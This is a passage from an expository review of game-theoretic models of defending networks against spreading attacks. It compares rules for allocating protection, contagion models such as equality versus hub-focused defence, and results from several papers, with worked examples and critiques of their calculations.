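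That result does not fit the budget and time limit of the main experiment. With six nodes, the budget would be 60 and the time limit 6. Uniform would then give every node 10 units of protection, so even the first capture would take more than 10 units of time and every attack would fail. Equality would also stop every attack, so a computed defence could not do better than either. This test must have used other values, which the paper does not give. Because a different ratio of budget to time can change which rule is best, the test is weak evidence of how near the leading rules came to the optimum at 80 or 1,000 nodes.

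## What happens when the rules of the game change

The rankings of the fifteen rules come from one version of the game, with one formula for activation times, one starting node and one round. Waniek and colleagues also ran three experiments that each change one of these settings, and a fourth that compares the rules with the best possible defence of a very small network. Two of the main findings, the weakness of Equality and the vulnerability of small-world networks, depend on the attacker having time to capture more than one or two nodes.

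### Changing how activation times grow

The first experiment raises every activation time to a power α, the parameter from the model of economic development. Capturing the first node takes time (d(v) + φ(v))^α, and capturing each later node takes time ((d(v) + φ(v)) / a(v))^α, where a(v) is again the number of captured neighbours. The original game has α = 1. If α were 0, every capture would take one unit of time and protection would be useless.

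The exponent α also controls how much captured neighbours help the attacker. A second captured neighbour divides the activation time by 2^α, which is about 1.7 when α is 0.8 and 2.4 when α is 1.25. The game was a borderline case of complex contagion with α = 1, but it fits the label better with α = 1.25 because a second captured neighbour more than halves the time.

Waniek and colleagues tested these two values on networks of 80 nodes, with the attacker using the best of the simple attacks. At 0.8, the results were much like the original game's. At 1.25, Equality became one of the best rules, and small-world networks were no longer the easiest to attack.

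A calculation with two nodes explains the change in Equality's rank. In a small-world network with an average degree of 10 and an average protection of 10, Equality sets each node's protection so that its degree plus protection equals 20. Under Uniform, a node of degree 8 has a total of 18. The second node in any attack has one captured neighbour, so the attacker needs the full activation time for each of the first two nodes. The table shows how long it takes to capture two linked nodes of degree 8.

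| α | Equality | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 1.25 | 84.6 | 74.2 |

The time limit for 80 nodes was 80 in the main experiment, and the paper mentions no change to it. When α is 0.8 or 1, the attacker captures both nodes well before the limit under either rule, so Equality's small extra delay hardly matters. When α is 1.25, the attacker has time to capture two nodes under Uniform but only one under Equality. This agrees with the paper's explanation that delaying the first capture matters more when all captures are harder.

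The same arithmetic explains much of the change in small-world networks. These networks were made from a ring in which every node has ten neighbours. The next table compares that ring with a tree. Both have 80 nodes and use Equality, and the attacker on the ring goes round the ring.

| α | Nodes lost on the ring | Nodes lost on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.09 | 5 | 5 |
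| 1.25 | 1 | 3 |

The first captures take longer on the ring because its nodes have more links. When α is 1.25, time runs out before the attacker reaches the later captures, which are quicker.

Waniek and colleagues give a different reason, which is that a higher α pushes the attacker harder to choose nodes with many captured neighbours and makes it less useful to reach all parts of the network quickly. But this should help an attacker on a clustered network, where such nodes are easy to find. An attacker who captures one node at a time can use little of the wider reach that Wan and colleagues attribute to random links, so stronger reinforcement should, if anything, make clustering more dangerous.

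Raising α from 1 to 1.25 also changed two things at once. It strengthened reinforcement, but it more than doubled the time needed to capture a typical first node, from 20 to 42.3, while the deadline stayed at 80. If the deadline rose in proportion, to about 169, the attacker would take 13 nodes on the ring and seven on the tree, and small-world networks might again be the easiest to attack. Scaling the deadline this way would isolate the effect of reinforcement.

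The value 1.25 is higher than the estimates of 1.03 and 1.09 in *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products*, but the ring is already no longer at a disadvantage at 1.09. The finding about small-world networks is therefore sensitive to a difference that would be hard to measure among customers or recruits.

### Two or three starting nodes

In the second experiment, the attacker chooses two or three starting nodes before spreading through links. It captures them one after another, and each takes the full d(v) + φ(v). The extra starting nodes therefore let the attacker jump to a distant part of the network, but not attack several places at once.

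The attacker usually did slightly better with more starts. A second start raised the share of nodes captured by less than 0.01 on average, or less than one node in a network of 80. The defence rules that worked well against one start also tended to work well against two or three.

The small gain makes sense because a second start takes at least as many resources as an ordinary second capture. An optimal attacker can always use the first two nodes of its best single-start attack as its two starts, without using more resources. It gains only if another pair of starts allows a better attack.

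Being forced to make a third start can harm the attacker. On the ring with α = 1, an ordinary third capture takes 10 units of time because the attacker already holds two neighbours, but a third start takes 20. With the forced start, the attacker captures only seven nodes by time 80 instead of nine.

Random graphs were the exception, because extra starting points gave the attacker little advantage there. Waniek and colleagues attribute this to the graphs' uniform structure. One part of a random graph is much like another, and an attacker who holds a node with about ten neighbours already has many targets to choose from.

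But the effect on defences that rely on a bottleneck could be much larger than the average. In the ten-node star with 100 units of protection on the centre, an attacker with one start captures one node by time 60. With three starts, it captures three outer nodes in three units of time. With unlimited starts at any node, it would capture all nine outer nodes.

### Repeated rounds

In the third experiment, the players play repeated rounds on the same network. Every node returns to the defender at the start of each round, and the total budget stays the same. The attacker always uses the optimal attack. The defender begins with one of the fifteen rules and then moves protection towards the nodes it lost in the previous round.

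If φⱼ(v) is the protection of node v in round j, the defender first calculates a weight for each node:

- ωⱼ(v) = r × φⱼ₋₁(v) if the attacker captured v in round j − 1
- ωⱼ(v) = φⱼ₋₁(v) otherwise

The factor r is a random number between 1 and 2, drawn separately for each captured node in each round. The defender then scales the weights to fit the budget:

φⱼ(v) = Φ × ωⱼ(v) / (sum of ωⱼ over all nodes)

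Over 100 simulations, this update reduced losses for defenders who started with a poor rule but increased them for those who started with the best ones. In most cases, almost all the starting rules led to similar losses.

The ten-node clique shows how a good defence gets worse. With a budget of 100, the Uniform rule gives each node 10 units and loses five nodes by time 60. Suppose r is 1.5 for each of those five. After scaling, they have 12 units each and the other five have 8. In the next round the attacker captures the weaker five by time 52.4 and then has time to capture one of the others, so the defender loses six nodes. The first attack had exposed no weakness, because all the nodes were equally protected and the attacker's choice among them was arbitrary.

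Waniek and colleagues suggest that the similar losses indicate an equilibrium. In game theory, players are at an equilibrium when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. That condition fails wherever the best starting rules got worse, because the defender could return to the original allocation and lose fewer nodes. The losses may have settled, but only because the defender keeps following the same update.

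The update also has a technical flaw. It multiplies by r, so a value of zero stays at zero. If the formula is used as printed, High Betweenness gives the end nodes of a tree no protection, and the defender can never correct this, however often the attacker captures those nodes.

Learning from attacks can work better than this. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) studies a defender who divides a budget among the links of a computer system while an attacker repeatedly chooses a path through it. This defender also multiplies the protection of attacked links, but counts all past attacks instead of just the last one and reacts less strongly to each attack as the record grows. In a system with 80 equally defensible links, each past attack multiplies a link's weight by about 1.29 after 100 rounds and 1.09 after 1,000. In the diffusion experiment,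 the average factor stays at 1.5. The defender also gives an unprotected link some protection after its first attack.

Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches its average profit against the best fixed defence. The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget freely, and that the attacker's costs rise in proportion to protection. In the diffusion game, the defender's loss jumps whenever one more node falls before the deadline, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

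The defender in the diffusion game also has less to learn. In one example from Barth and colleagues, the attacker values only one of many identical-looking targets, and the defender finds out which by watching. In the diffusion game, the defender already knows the network and every node has the same value, so the defender learns nothing from the attacks that it couldn't work out in advance with enough computing power.

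Learning is more useful when the attackers themselves change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, let the number of attackers, their preferences and the number of targets each can hit vary from round to round. They measure regret, which is how much worse the defender does in total than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Their methods keep expected regret after T rounds to the order of √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can guarantee slower growth in general. Their game has no contagion, so it remains an open question whether a similar method would work when an attacker steers the spread.

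### Computing the best defence

The last experiment replaces the simple rules with a mixed-integer linear programme. The programme starts with a list of possible attacks, each an order in which to capture the nodes, and looks for the allocation that saves the most nodes against whichever attack on the list does the most damage.

Its constraints require the following:

- No node has negative protection, and the total is within the budget.
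- For each attack and each position in it, a yes-or-no variable records whether the node in that position is saved. The answer can be yes only if the attacker needs at least T to get that far.
- Every attack on the list leaves at least k nodes saved.

The programme makes k as large as possible. It can do this with linear constraints because a fixed order of attack also fixes the number of captured neighbours at each step. In the four-node network, a triangle of A, B and C with D linked only to A, an attacker who takes B, C and A in that order finishes the third capture at

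(2 + φ(B)) + (2 + φ(C)) + (3 + φ(A)) / 2

The earlier allocation of 3.5 units to A and 2.25 each to B and C brings this to 11.75. If T is 11.5, the programme can count both A and D as saved against this attack.

This approach is difficult because the list of possible attack orders can grow quickly with the size of the network. The four-node network has 14 orders. A six-node network can have up to 720, which requires 4,320 yes-or-no variables, and a ten-node network can have more than 3.6 million orders.

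The allocation that Waniek and colleagues computed for networks with six nodes and an average degree of 2 clearly beat most of the rules, but the centrality rules came close. Waniek and colleagues suggest that, at least on very small and simple networks, centrality measures may come close to capturing what makes a good defence. All the simple attacks did about equally well.

These networks were too simple to show how the rules compare with the best defence of a large network. If the attacker captures a whole connected network, the number of already captured neighbours each node has when it is captured, added up over all nodes, equals the number of links, because each link is counted once, when its second end is captured. In a connected network with six nodes and six links, the five captures after the first therefore share six links, so only one of them can benefit from a second captured neighbour.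 In an 80-node network with an average degree of 10, a node has about five captured neighbours when it is captured, averaged over a complete attack. The six-node test therefore includes almost none of the reinforcement that makes the larger networks hard to defend.

With so few nodes, a rule can also lose only a few more nodes than the best defence. The gap can be much wider on larger networks. On the ten-node star, for example, Equality can lose nine nodes when the best defence loses one. The leading rules on 80 and 1,000 nodes could therefore be nearly optimal or far from it.

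A programme with a shorter list of attacks could narrow this down. *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (2020) studies a related game in which the defender blocks nodes and the attacker then chooses where to start spreading harmful content. One of its methods is constraint generation, which adds constraints as needed instead of including them all at the start. In the diffusion game, this would mean finding the best defence against a few attacks, adding the attack that does the most damage against that defence, and repeating. Each round would require finding the optimal attack, which the exact method can do on some networks of 80 nodes.

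Even with an incomplete list of attacks, the solution would give an upper limit on the number of nodes that any defence can save, because leaving out attacks can only make the defender's task look easier. If a simple rule came close to that limit, the defender would know that no other defence could save many more nodes.

### Which findings survive

The general ranking of the defence rules held with a slightly lower α and with one or two extra starting nodes. Attack methods that worked well in the original game usually also worked well at both new values of α.

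When captures become much slower, Equality no longer ranks poorly and small-world networks are no longer weak. A defender therefore needs to estimate how many nodes an attacker could capture before being discovered. If it is only one or two, Equality is a strong choice, even on networks where it did badly in the main experiment. If the attack is likely to last longer, Uniform or a suitable centrality rule is safer, and the defender should not abandon it just because some nodes were captured in the last attack.

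## When the attacker picks the target and chance does the rest

The Equality rule goes back to games with random spread, in which the attacker decides only where to strike first.

### Two targets

Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016), in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, analyse the smallest case, with two defenders who each own one target. An attack on a target with security level s succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s). If it succeeds, it spreads to the other target with probability q and must then overcome that target's security too. The attacker sees both security levels and chooses which target to attack, aiming to destroy as many targets as possible.

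If the attacker picks target 1, the average number of targets destroyed is

1/(1 + s₁) + q / ((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂))

The first term is the chance that target 1 falls, and the second is the chance that target 2 falls as well. The second term is the same whichever target the attacker picks, so the attacker should pick the less secure one.

Suppose contagion is certain (q = 1) and there are two units of security to divide. The table shows the average number of targets destroyed.

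| Security levels | Attacker picks the weaker target | A coin toss picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The equal split is best in both columns. Security has diminishing returns here, since the first unit on a target cuts the attack's chance of success from 1 to 1/2, but the second cuts it only from 1/2 to 1/3. This is enough to make the equal split best when the attacker picks a target by coin toss. An uneven split does even worse against an attacker who can see the security levels, because the attack always goes to the weaker target. Seeing the levels doesn't help the attacker if they are equal.

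Splitting a fixed total equally is also best in the paper's version with more targets, where the attack can spread from the first target to any of the others but no further.

### When each owner buys their own security

Bachrach and colleagues are mainly interested in separate owners, whose security can shield each other from contagion but can also divert the attacker.

Suppose contagion is certain, each target is worth 1 to its owner, and each owner can buy up to two units of security at 0.2 each. If both buy one unit, each ends up with 0.425 on average. If one owner buys a second unit, the attacker targets the other owner, and the first owner's average rises to 0.433. The other owner's best response is to buy a second unit too, which leaves both with 0.378. Neither owner would then gain by going back to one unit alone, because the attacker would target that owner, whose average would fall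 to 0.3.

At a price of 0.6, the owners may instead buy too little security. Their combined payoff is highest when each buys one unit, but if neither has any security, neither wants to be the first to pay 0.6 for a 50% chance of survival. Cerdeiro, Dziubinski and Goyal also find in *Contagion Risk and Network Design* that separate owners can spend too much or too little, depending on the cost of security.

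If the owners can buy any amount, they never settle on fixed levels. When their levels are equal, each gains by buying slightly more than the other. When they are unequal, at least one owner would do better with a different amount. In equilibrium they choose their levels at random. With no contagion and a price of 1 per unit, each buys two thirds of a unit on average. Together they spend 1.33 to reduce the expected loss from one target to two thirds of a target, and this uses up everything they would otherwise have kept. They would do better to buy nothing and accept the loss of one target. (The paper puts the joint optimum in this case at about 0.29 units each, but its own theorem gives zero.)

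These owners buy less security when contagion is higher, because diverting the attacker to the other target helps an owner less if the attack will probably spread back from there.

If the attack strikes at random, an owner gains nothing from being harder to attack than the other owner. At a price of 1 per unit, neither owner buys any security, although both would gain from buying some if q were above one half. Bachrach and colleagues therefore suggest taxing security when attackers can observe it, whereas the usual advice for random attacks is to subsidise it. The example with a price of 0.6 shows that a tax could backfire where security is already expensive.

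Overspending can get worse with more owners. In the simplest model of *Multidefender Security Games*, the targets do not infect each other, and each owner chooses the probability of guarding their own. The attacker picks the target least likely to be guarded, so extra coverage elsewhere is wasted, and the joint optimum guards all targets with equal probability. Suppose ten owners each have a target worth 5, and guarding one costs 1. The attacker can destroy only one target, so the owners would lose least in total by guarding none and losing 5. But in equilibrium they all guard their targets with certainty, at a total cost of 10.

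When the targets can infect each other, dividing control among more owners increases overspending if the links are weak. If the links are strong, a moderate number of owners spend much too little, but a large number can come close to the optimum, presumably because the temptation to rely on others and the temptation to divert the attacker then roughly cancel out.

*Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar pattern for leaked documents. In the model, people pass confidential documents to their contacts, and an attacker then breaks into one person's files. If the attacker chooses the victim strategically, people overspend on security when they share little and underspend when they share a lot. If the victim is chosen at random, people always underspend.

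### Immune and susceptible nodes

With only two targets, neither can shield the rest of a network from the attacker. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) studies networks of any shape. Each owner pays for a probability that their node is immune; otherwise it is susceptible. The attack starts at one node. If that node is susceptible, the infection reaches every node connected to it by a chain of susceptible nodes. The spread has no time limit, and one infected neighbour is enough to infect a susceptible node.

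Immune nodes protect others as well as themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues call a node a gatekeeper between two others if every path between them passes through it.

The row of five nodes from the section on trees shows how much this matters. Suppose the defender has the budget either to make one node immune with certainty or to divide the same total probability of immunity among several. The table gives the average number of infections.

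| Chance that each node is immune | Random start | Attacker's best start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every node | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

Equal protection is the worst of the three, even though the attacker cannot control the spread. Making the middle node immune splits the row in half, so no attack can infect more than two nodes.

Separate owners have little reason to protect the middle so heavily. Each cares about how likely the infection is to reach their own node, whereas a central defender also considers the nodes it could infect next. When protection is expensive and everyone buys little, the owners in the row all face nearly the same risk from a random attack and buy nearly the same amount. Those at the ends buy slightly less because an infection usually has to pass through more nodes to reach them.

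A central defender would instead begin with what Acemoglu and colleagues call gatekeeping centrality. In a connected network, a node's gatekeeping centrality is the average number of infections the defender would prevent by making only that node immune, if the attack started at random. In the row it is 3.4 for the middle node, 3 for its neighbours and 1.8 for the ends. If the middle node is immune, an attack that starts there infects nobody and one that starts elsewhere infects two nodes, so the average falls from five infections to 1.6.

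Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every owner buys too little protection under random attack if protection is expensive enough to keep all purchases small. When purchases are larger, some owners may buy too much because others buy too little. Suppose five nodes form a star, the attack starts at a random node, an infection costs the node's owner 1, and full immunity costs 0.3. If the four outer owners buy immunity, the central node faces only a 0.2 chance of infection, so its owner does not buy immunity. An outer owner who gave up immunity would face a 0.4 chance of infection, from attacks starting at their own node or the centre, so the outer owners keep it. The owners spend 1.2 and suffer 0.2 infections on average, for a total cost of 1.4. Making only the centre immune would cost 0.3 and allow 0.8 infections on average, for a total of 1.1.

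This equilibrium has fewer infections than the better arrangement, but it wastes money. The better arrangement is also an equilibrium, so the owners might reach it instead. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) use a similar star in an earlier version of the paper, although at the costs they give, the outer owners would buy less than full immunity.

### An attacker who chooses the odds

In the strategic version of the model, the attacker chooses the probability that the attack starts at each node. The attacker incurs a larger penalty for concentrating the attack on a few nodes, because this requires precise knowledge of which nodes are poorly protected. A parameter θ sets the size of this penalty. If θ is very high, the attacker spreads the probability almost evenly and the attack is nearly random. If θ is low, small differences in protection can redirect the attack.

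In one of the paper's examples, two computers are linked, and the cost of immunity rises steeply as immunity approaches certainty. The three cases below use the cost functions from that example.

| Who decides, and against which attack | Chance that each computer is immune |
|---|---|
| Separate owners, random attack | 0.59 |
| A central defender, either attack | 0.63 |
| Separate owners, strategic attack | 0.71 |

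The owners buy too little protection when they cannot influence the attacker and too much when they can. The paper reports 0.66 for the latter case, but its formulas give 0.71. Both figures are above the joint optimum.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in networks where every node has the same position, owners always buy too little protection if θ is at least 1. Owners buy too much if θ is small enough and the cost of protection rises steeply enough to keep the equilibrium stable.

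On an irregular network, an owner may even buy less protection because the attacker is strategic. Suppose an owner's node joins several branches of a tree. An attack that starts in a small branch must pass through that node to reach most of the network, so protecting the node makes the attacker more likely to start in a larger branch. If the larger branches are close to the node, with few gatekeepers in between, the owner may prefer the attack to start in the small branch.

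### A formula for small budgets

Botteghi and colleagues use the same infection process in their game between an attacker and a single defender, who may value the nodes differently.

The defender minimises the expected value of its infected nodes plus the cost of protection. If the budget is small and the attacker spreads the odds almost evenly, the best chance of immunity for node v is approximately

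x(v) = g(v)/α + m(v)/α²

where α sets the cost of protection, so a large α means a small budget. The main term, g(v), is the value the defender would save on average by making only v immune, if the attack started at random. If all nodes are worth 1, it is the gatekeeping centrality. If the defender in the row of five cares only about the first node, g is 1 for that node and then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 along the row. The defender still protects the other nodes because each can stop attacks that start further away.

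The correction m(v) has two parts. The first accounts for interactions between pairs of protected nodes. On a ring, one immune node cannot separate two others, but two immune nodes can, so protecting one makes protecting the other more useful. When nodes are in a row, two immune nodes may block the same route, so the second is partly redundant. The other part of m(v) accounts for the attacker's response and shrinks as θ grows.

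The formula gives the most protection to bridges between communities, because an immune bridge can save whole communities while any other immune node usually saves only itself. One of the paper's test networks has three communities of ten nodes, joined in a line by two links. If all nodes are equally valuable and each community stays connected after losing any one node, the four nodes at the ends of those links have g of about 14 or 15, and every other node has about 2.

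More surprisingly, the nodes the attacker valued most received less protection than others. This happened whether the attacker wanted a single node in the first community or the whole central community. Botteghi and colleagues call this "cyber-deception" and suggest that the attacker misleads the defender into protecting other nodes by starting some distance from the ones it wants.

That explanation does not fit the model. Leaving aside the cost of concentrating the attack, an attacker who wants to reach one node can't do better than to start there. An attack that starts elsewhere succeeds only if that node is susceptible and can be reached through other susceptible nodes. The defender also knows how the attacker will respond to each allocation, so it is hard to see how the attacker could mislead the defender.

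In a network of two linked nodes, A and B, the opposite happens, and the defender should give more protection to the node the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants only A and the defender values both equally. With α = 5 and θ = 1, the defender should make A immune with probability 0.27 and B with probability 0.23, compared with 0.25 for each against a random attack.

The reported result may come from an algebra error. The proof drops a factor of n from the part of the formula that describes the attacker's response. A calculation that repeated this error would sharply reduce the protection of the nodes the attacker favours. The error doesn't affect the main term g, so the result about bridges still holds.

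For larger budgets, the defender needs the actual probabilities of infection, and the work of calculating them grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Botteghi and colleagues replace these probabilities with the expected number of open paths from the starting node, counting only paths up to a certain length. This is much quicker to compute, and the maximum length also acts as a rough time limit. They report that the choice of maximum length hardly affects the results.

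With this measure, they find that random networks with more links are harder to defend, because an infection has more ways around any immune node. Defence is easier when the attacker wants only a small part of the network. A defender that cares about only a small part can protect it with fewer resources, but the risk to the rest increases.

### Testing the allocation on other kinds of contagion

The formula assumes that an infection has already spread as far as it can. To see whether the resulting defence works when infections unfold over time, Botteghi and colleagues simulated three processes:

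- In the first, infected nodes pass on the infection with some probability at each step and never recover.
- In the second, infected nodes can recover and then catch the infection again.
- In the third, a node becomes infected once a large enough share of its neighbours are infected. Protection makes this harder, and infected nodes can recover.

They compared the optimised defence with no defence and with a reshuffle that assigns the same amounts of protection to nodes at random. The optimised defence did better than both under all three processes. For the first process, they report that its advantage was clearest with medium budgets, which were large enough to slow the infection but too small to stop it.

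These results suggest that the allocation does not depend heavily on one model of contagion, but a random reshuffle is easy to beat because it ignores the shape of the network and can put the most protection where it does the least good. Botteghi and colleagues did not test Uniform, which would at least leave no node exposed by accident, or High Betweenness, which would also favour the bridges. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, betweenness ranks the nodes of a tree in the same order as gatekeeping centrality. High Betweenness might therefore do nearly as well as the optimised defence for much less work, even though it was often a poor choice against a steered attack.

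### Why equal security stops working

The earlier results favoured equal security, but Equality performed poorly in most of Waniek and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the difference to the steered spread, though their experiments also changed the number of targets and placed them in irregular networks.

Equality can still be the best defence when the attacker picks the target. Suppose the security diffusion game has only two linked nodes and a budget of 10. Each node has degree 1, so Equality delays the first capture until time 6 and the second until time 12. Any other way of spending the budget makes the first capture earlier and leaves the second at 12.

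The first problem arises when some nodes matter more than others because of their position. Equal protection can then be poor even when chance directs the spread, as in the row of five. The defender should instead equalise the damage that the attacker can expect from each possible starting node, as far as the budget allows.

This is easy to calculate in the model of de Witte and colleagues, because protection there affects only direct attacks. Suppose ten people form a star and each document passes along a link with probability 0.5. The central person then holds 5.5 documents on average, and each of the others holds 3.5. A single defender responsible for the whole network should spend nothing on the others until the central person has a 36% chance of blocking an attack, at which point the expected loss from attacking anyone is 3.5.

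Equal security also relies on partial protection being useful. *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) models an attack that reaches every node within a fixed distance of its start and damages those whose protection is below a threshold. Suppose ten nodes are all linked to each other, each needs one unit of protection, and the defender has five units. Dividing the units equally saves no nodes, while fully protecting five nodes saves those five. Bai and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, even though the attacker only has to compare the possible starting nodes.

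A steered spread adds two more problems:

1. **The attacker keeps choosing.** In the two-target game, the attacker makes one choice, and equal security removes any advantage from choosing well. In the diffusion game, the attacker makes a new choice after every capture, and Equality is designed only to delay the first.
2. **Protection weakens as the attack proceeds.** In the two-target game, a target with one unit of security has the same half chance of resisting an attack whether the attack is direct or comes from the other target. In the diffusion game, each captured neighbour makes a node quicker to capture, and the hubs that Equality leaves with little or no protection have the most neighbours.

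## Giving more protection to well-connected nodes

The Equality rule gives hubs the least protection. Researchers studying network design, epidemics and contests over links have all found conditions in which the opposite policy works well. But hubs matter for a different reason in each field, so a result from one may not hold in another.

### A network built around one protected hub

In *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, Goyal and Vigier (2014) let the defender choose the links as well as the protection. The defender moves first, connecting *n* nodes in any way and dividing *d* units of defence among them. The attacker sees the network and its defences, then places *a* units of attack on nodes of its choice.

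An attacked node without defence falls at once, and so does every node the attacker can reach from it through undefended nodes. When attack units meet a defended node, they fight for it. If A attack units face D defence units, the attacker wins with probability

A^γ / (A^γ + D^γ)

where γ sets how much the larger force is favoured. This is another form of the Tullock contest function. The loser forfeits its units and the winner keeps all of its own, so a successful attack moves on at full strength to whichever node the attacker chooses. The attacker therefore steers the spread, although chance decides each fight. There is no time limit.

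The defender wants the surviving nodes to stay connected. A connected group of x survivors has value f(x), and each extra node adds more value than the one before. If value comes from pairs of nodes that can communicate, f(x) is roughly x². If any subset of the nodes might do a useful task together, f(x) is 2ˣ − 1.

Goyal and Vigier's main result is that, among connected networks, the best is a star with all the defence at its centre. *Conflict and Networks*, a later survey by Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), gives the conditions: the network must be large, and a must be a whole multiple of d, so the attacker has at least as many units as the defender. The result holds for every γ. With f(x) = 2ˣ − 1, the protected star is the only optimum. With f(x) = x², it gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as the network grows.

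The survey illustrates the argument with 12 nodes and four units each for the attacker and defender. Against a protected star, the attacker captures four outer nodes with one unit each. The four units then attack the centre together and win half the time.

Suppose the defender instead builds two linked hubs, each with two units of defence and five outer nodes. The attacker captures two outer nodes on each side and attacks each hub with two units. If it wins at only one hub, the two winning units then attack the other. The table also includes a third design, in which the defender removes the link between the hubs.

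| | One hub | Two linked hubs | Two separate stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that eight nodes survive | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that four nodes survive | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that none survive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average number of survivors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average value if f(x) = x² | 32 | 20 | 16 |

The second hub does not make a total loss less likely, because the link between the hubs gives the attacker another chance. Removing the link halves that risk, but it also halves the average value compared with the single star, since two groups of four are worth less than one group of eight. A defender who only counted survivors would find the single star and the two separate stars equally good on average, and might prefer the separate stars because they are less risky.

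The star theorem compares only connected networks. Goyal and Vigier also identify conditions under which several hubs or several separate components are best. A defender with no defence units does best to split the network up.

As in the security diffusion game, the centre is worth protecting because the attack cannot spread around it, but the defender still loses the nodes where the attack starts (four in this example).

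The design also depends on the hub actually using its protection. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies networks where some nodes only pretend to use their protection. A central designer's best network is then either a generalised star with a protected core or a set of unprotected components of equal size.

Separate owners would not keep only the centre of a star network protected. In the model of Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, each owner decides whether to buy protection, and Dziubiński and colleagues report that on a star either every owner buys it or nobody does. If only the centre were protected, an outer owner who expected to be attacked would buy protection too, diverting the attack to someone else.

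### Protecting a hub when attacks do not spread

A hub can also be worth protecting because it holds the network together. In a model by Dziubiński and Goyal (2012), the attacker removes up to k undefended nodes, and the attack does not spread. In the simplest version, the network is worthless unless the remaining nodes are all connected.

The defender has two sensible ways to keep the nodes connected. It can build a star and defend the centre, which takes n − 1 links and one unit of defence. Or it can defend nothing and build enough links that removing any k nodes doesn't split the network, which takes n(k + 1)/2 links, rounded up. With ten nodes and two removals, the star needs nine links and the undefended network needs 15, so the star is cheaper if defending one node costs less than six links.

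Extra links substitute for defence here because they give the surviving nodes other ways to reach each other. In Goyal and Vigier's model, extra links would also let the attack spread along more paths.

### When links have value of their own

A star connects all its nodes with as few links as possible, but its outer nodes can communicate with each other only through the centre. Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, makes this lack of direct links a disadvantage by valuing each node at its degree. Every link then adds 2 to the network's total value, 1 for each node it joins, and costs the defender c to build.

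The attacker sees the network and attacks one node. At the same time, the defender protects a fixed number of nodes without knowing which node the attacker has chosen. If the attacked node is unprotected, the defender loses that node's value, but the attack does not spread.

The defender has to randomise, like the police in the airport example, and so does the attacker. The defender protects valuable nodes more often, so that the attacker expects the same gain from every node it might choose. On a ten-node star with three units of protection, the defender covers the centre 91% of the time and each outer node 23%, and the expected loss is only 0.77.

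The next table compares this star with two other networks under the same rules. In the core network, three nodes link to every other node, and the remaining seven link only to those three. The last three columns give the defender's payoff, which is the value of the network minus the cost of the links and the expected loss.

| Network | Links | Expected loss | c = 1 | c = 1.85 | c = 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
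| Star | 9 | 0.77 | 8.2 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Core network | 24 | 2.63 | 21.4 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Complete network | 45 | 6.30 | 38.7 | 0.45 | −0.90 |

The star always has the smallest expected loss, but it has the best payoff of the three only when a link costs almost as much as it is worth. Stupak finds more generally that the protected star is the most secure connected network but also the least efficient, and that in most circumstances it does not give the highest payoff. When protection is scarce, the best design is often a "maxi-core" network, with a fully connected core and a sparse periphery.

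This doesn't refute Goyal and Vigier's theorem, because Stupak changed how attacks work as well as the value of links. An attack in Stupak's game can destroy only one node, so a complete network of ten nodes never loses more than a tenth of its value. If attacks could spread, dense links would be much more dangerous. But the comparison shows that the case for the star depends on what the network is for. A company whose staff need to work with each other directly would give up a lot by routing everything through one protected office.

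### Curing hubs faster

Epidemic models usually let nodes recover. In the contact process, an infected node v infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at a cure rate c(v), after which it can be infected again. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a unit of time. The defender has a limited supply of antidote and uses it to raise the cure rates.

In *How to distribute antidote to control epidemics*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) analysed cure rates proportional either to a node's degree or to its number of infected neighbours. They proved that if every node's cure rate equals its degree, the infection very probably dies out within a time proportional to log n. In *Distributing antidote using PageRank vectors*, Chung, Horn and Tsiatas built on this result for infection rates below 1.

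A short calculation shows why it holds on any network where every node has a neighbour. An infected node with d neighbours causes new infections at a rate of at most βd and recovers at rate d, so on average it infects fewer than one other node before it recovers. The expected number of infected nodes at time t is therefore at most

n × e^(−(1 − β)t)

If β = 0.5 and all 1,000 nodes start infected, the chance that any infection remains falls below 1% by about time 23. With a million nodes, this takes until about time 37.

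Uniform cure gives the same result as the degree rule when all nodes have the same degree, but it can fail badly when there is a hub. In a star with 10,000 outer nodes and β = 0.5, the degree rule uses 20,000 units of antidote, half of them on the centre. Dividing the same amount equally gives each node about 2 units. An infected centre then infects about 2,000 outer nodes before it recovers, and these reinfect it almost immediately, so the infection can last an extremely long time.

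To stop this, the defender has to ensure that an infected centre causes less than one reinfection of itself on average. If every node has cure rate c, the centre infects roughly βn/c outer nodes, where n is now the number of outer nodes, and each of those reinfects the centre with probability about β/c. The product is below 1 only if c is above β√n, which is 50 here. The uniform rule would therefore need about 500,000 units, 25 times as many as the degree rule.

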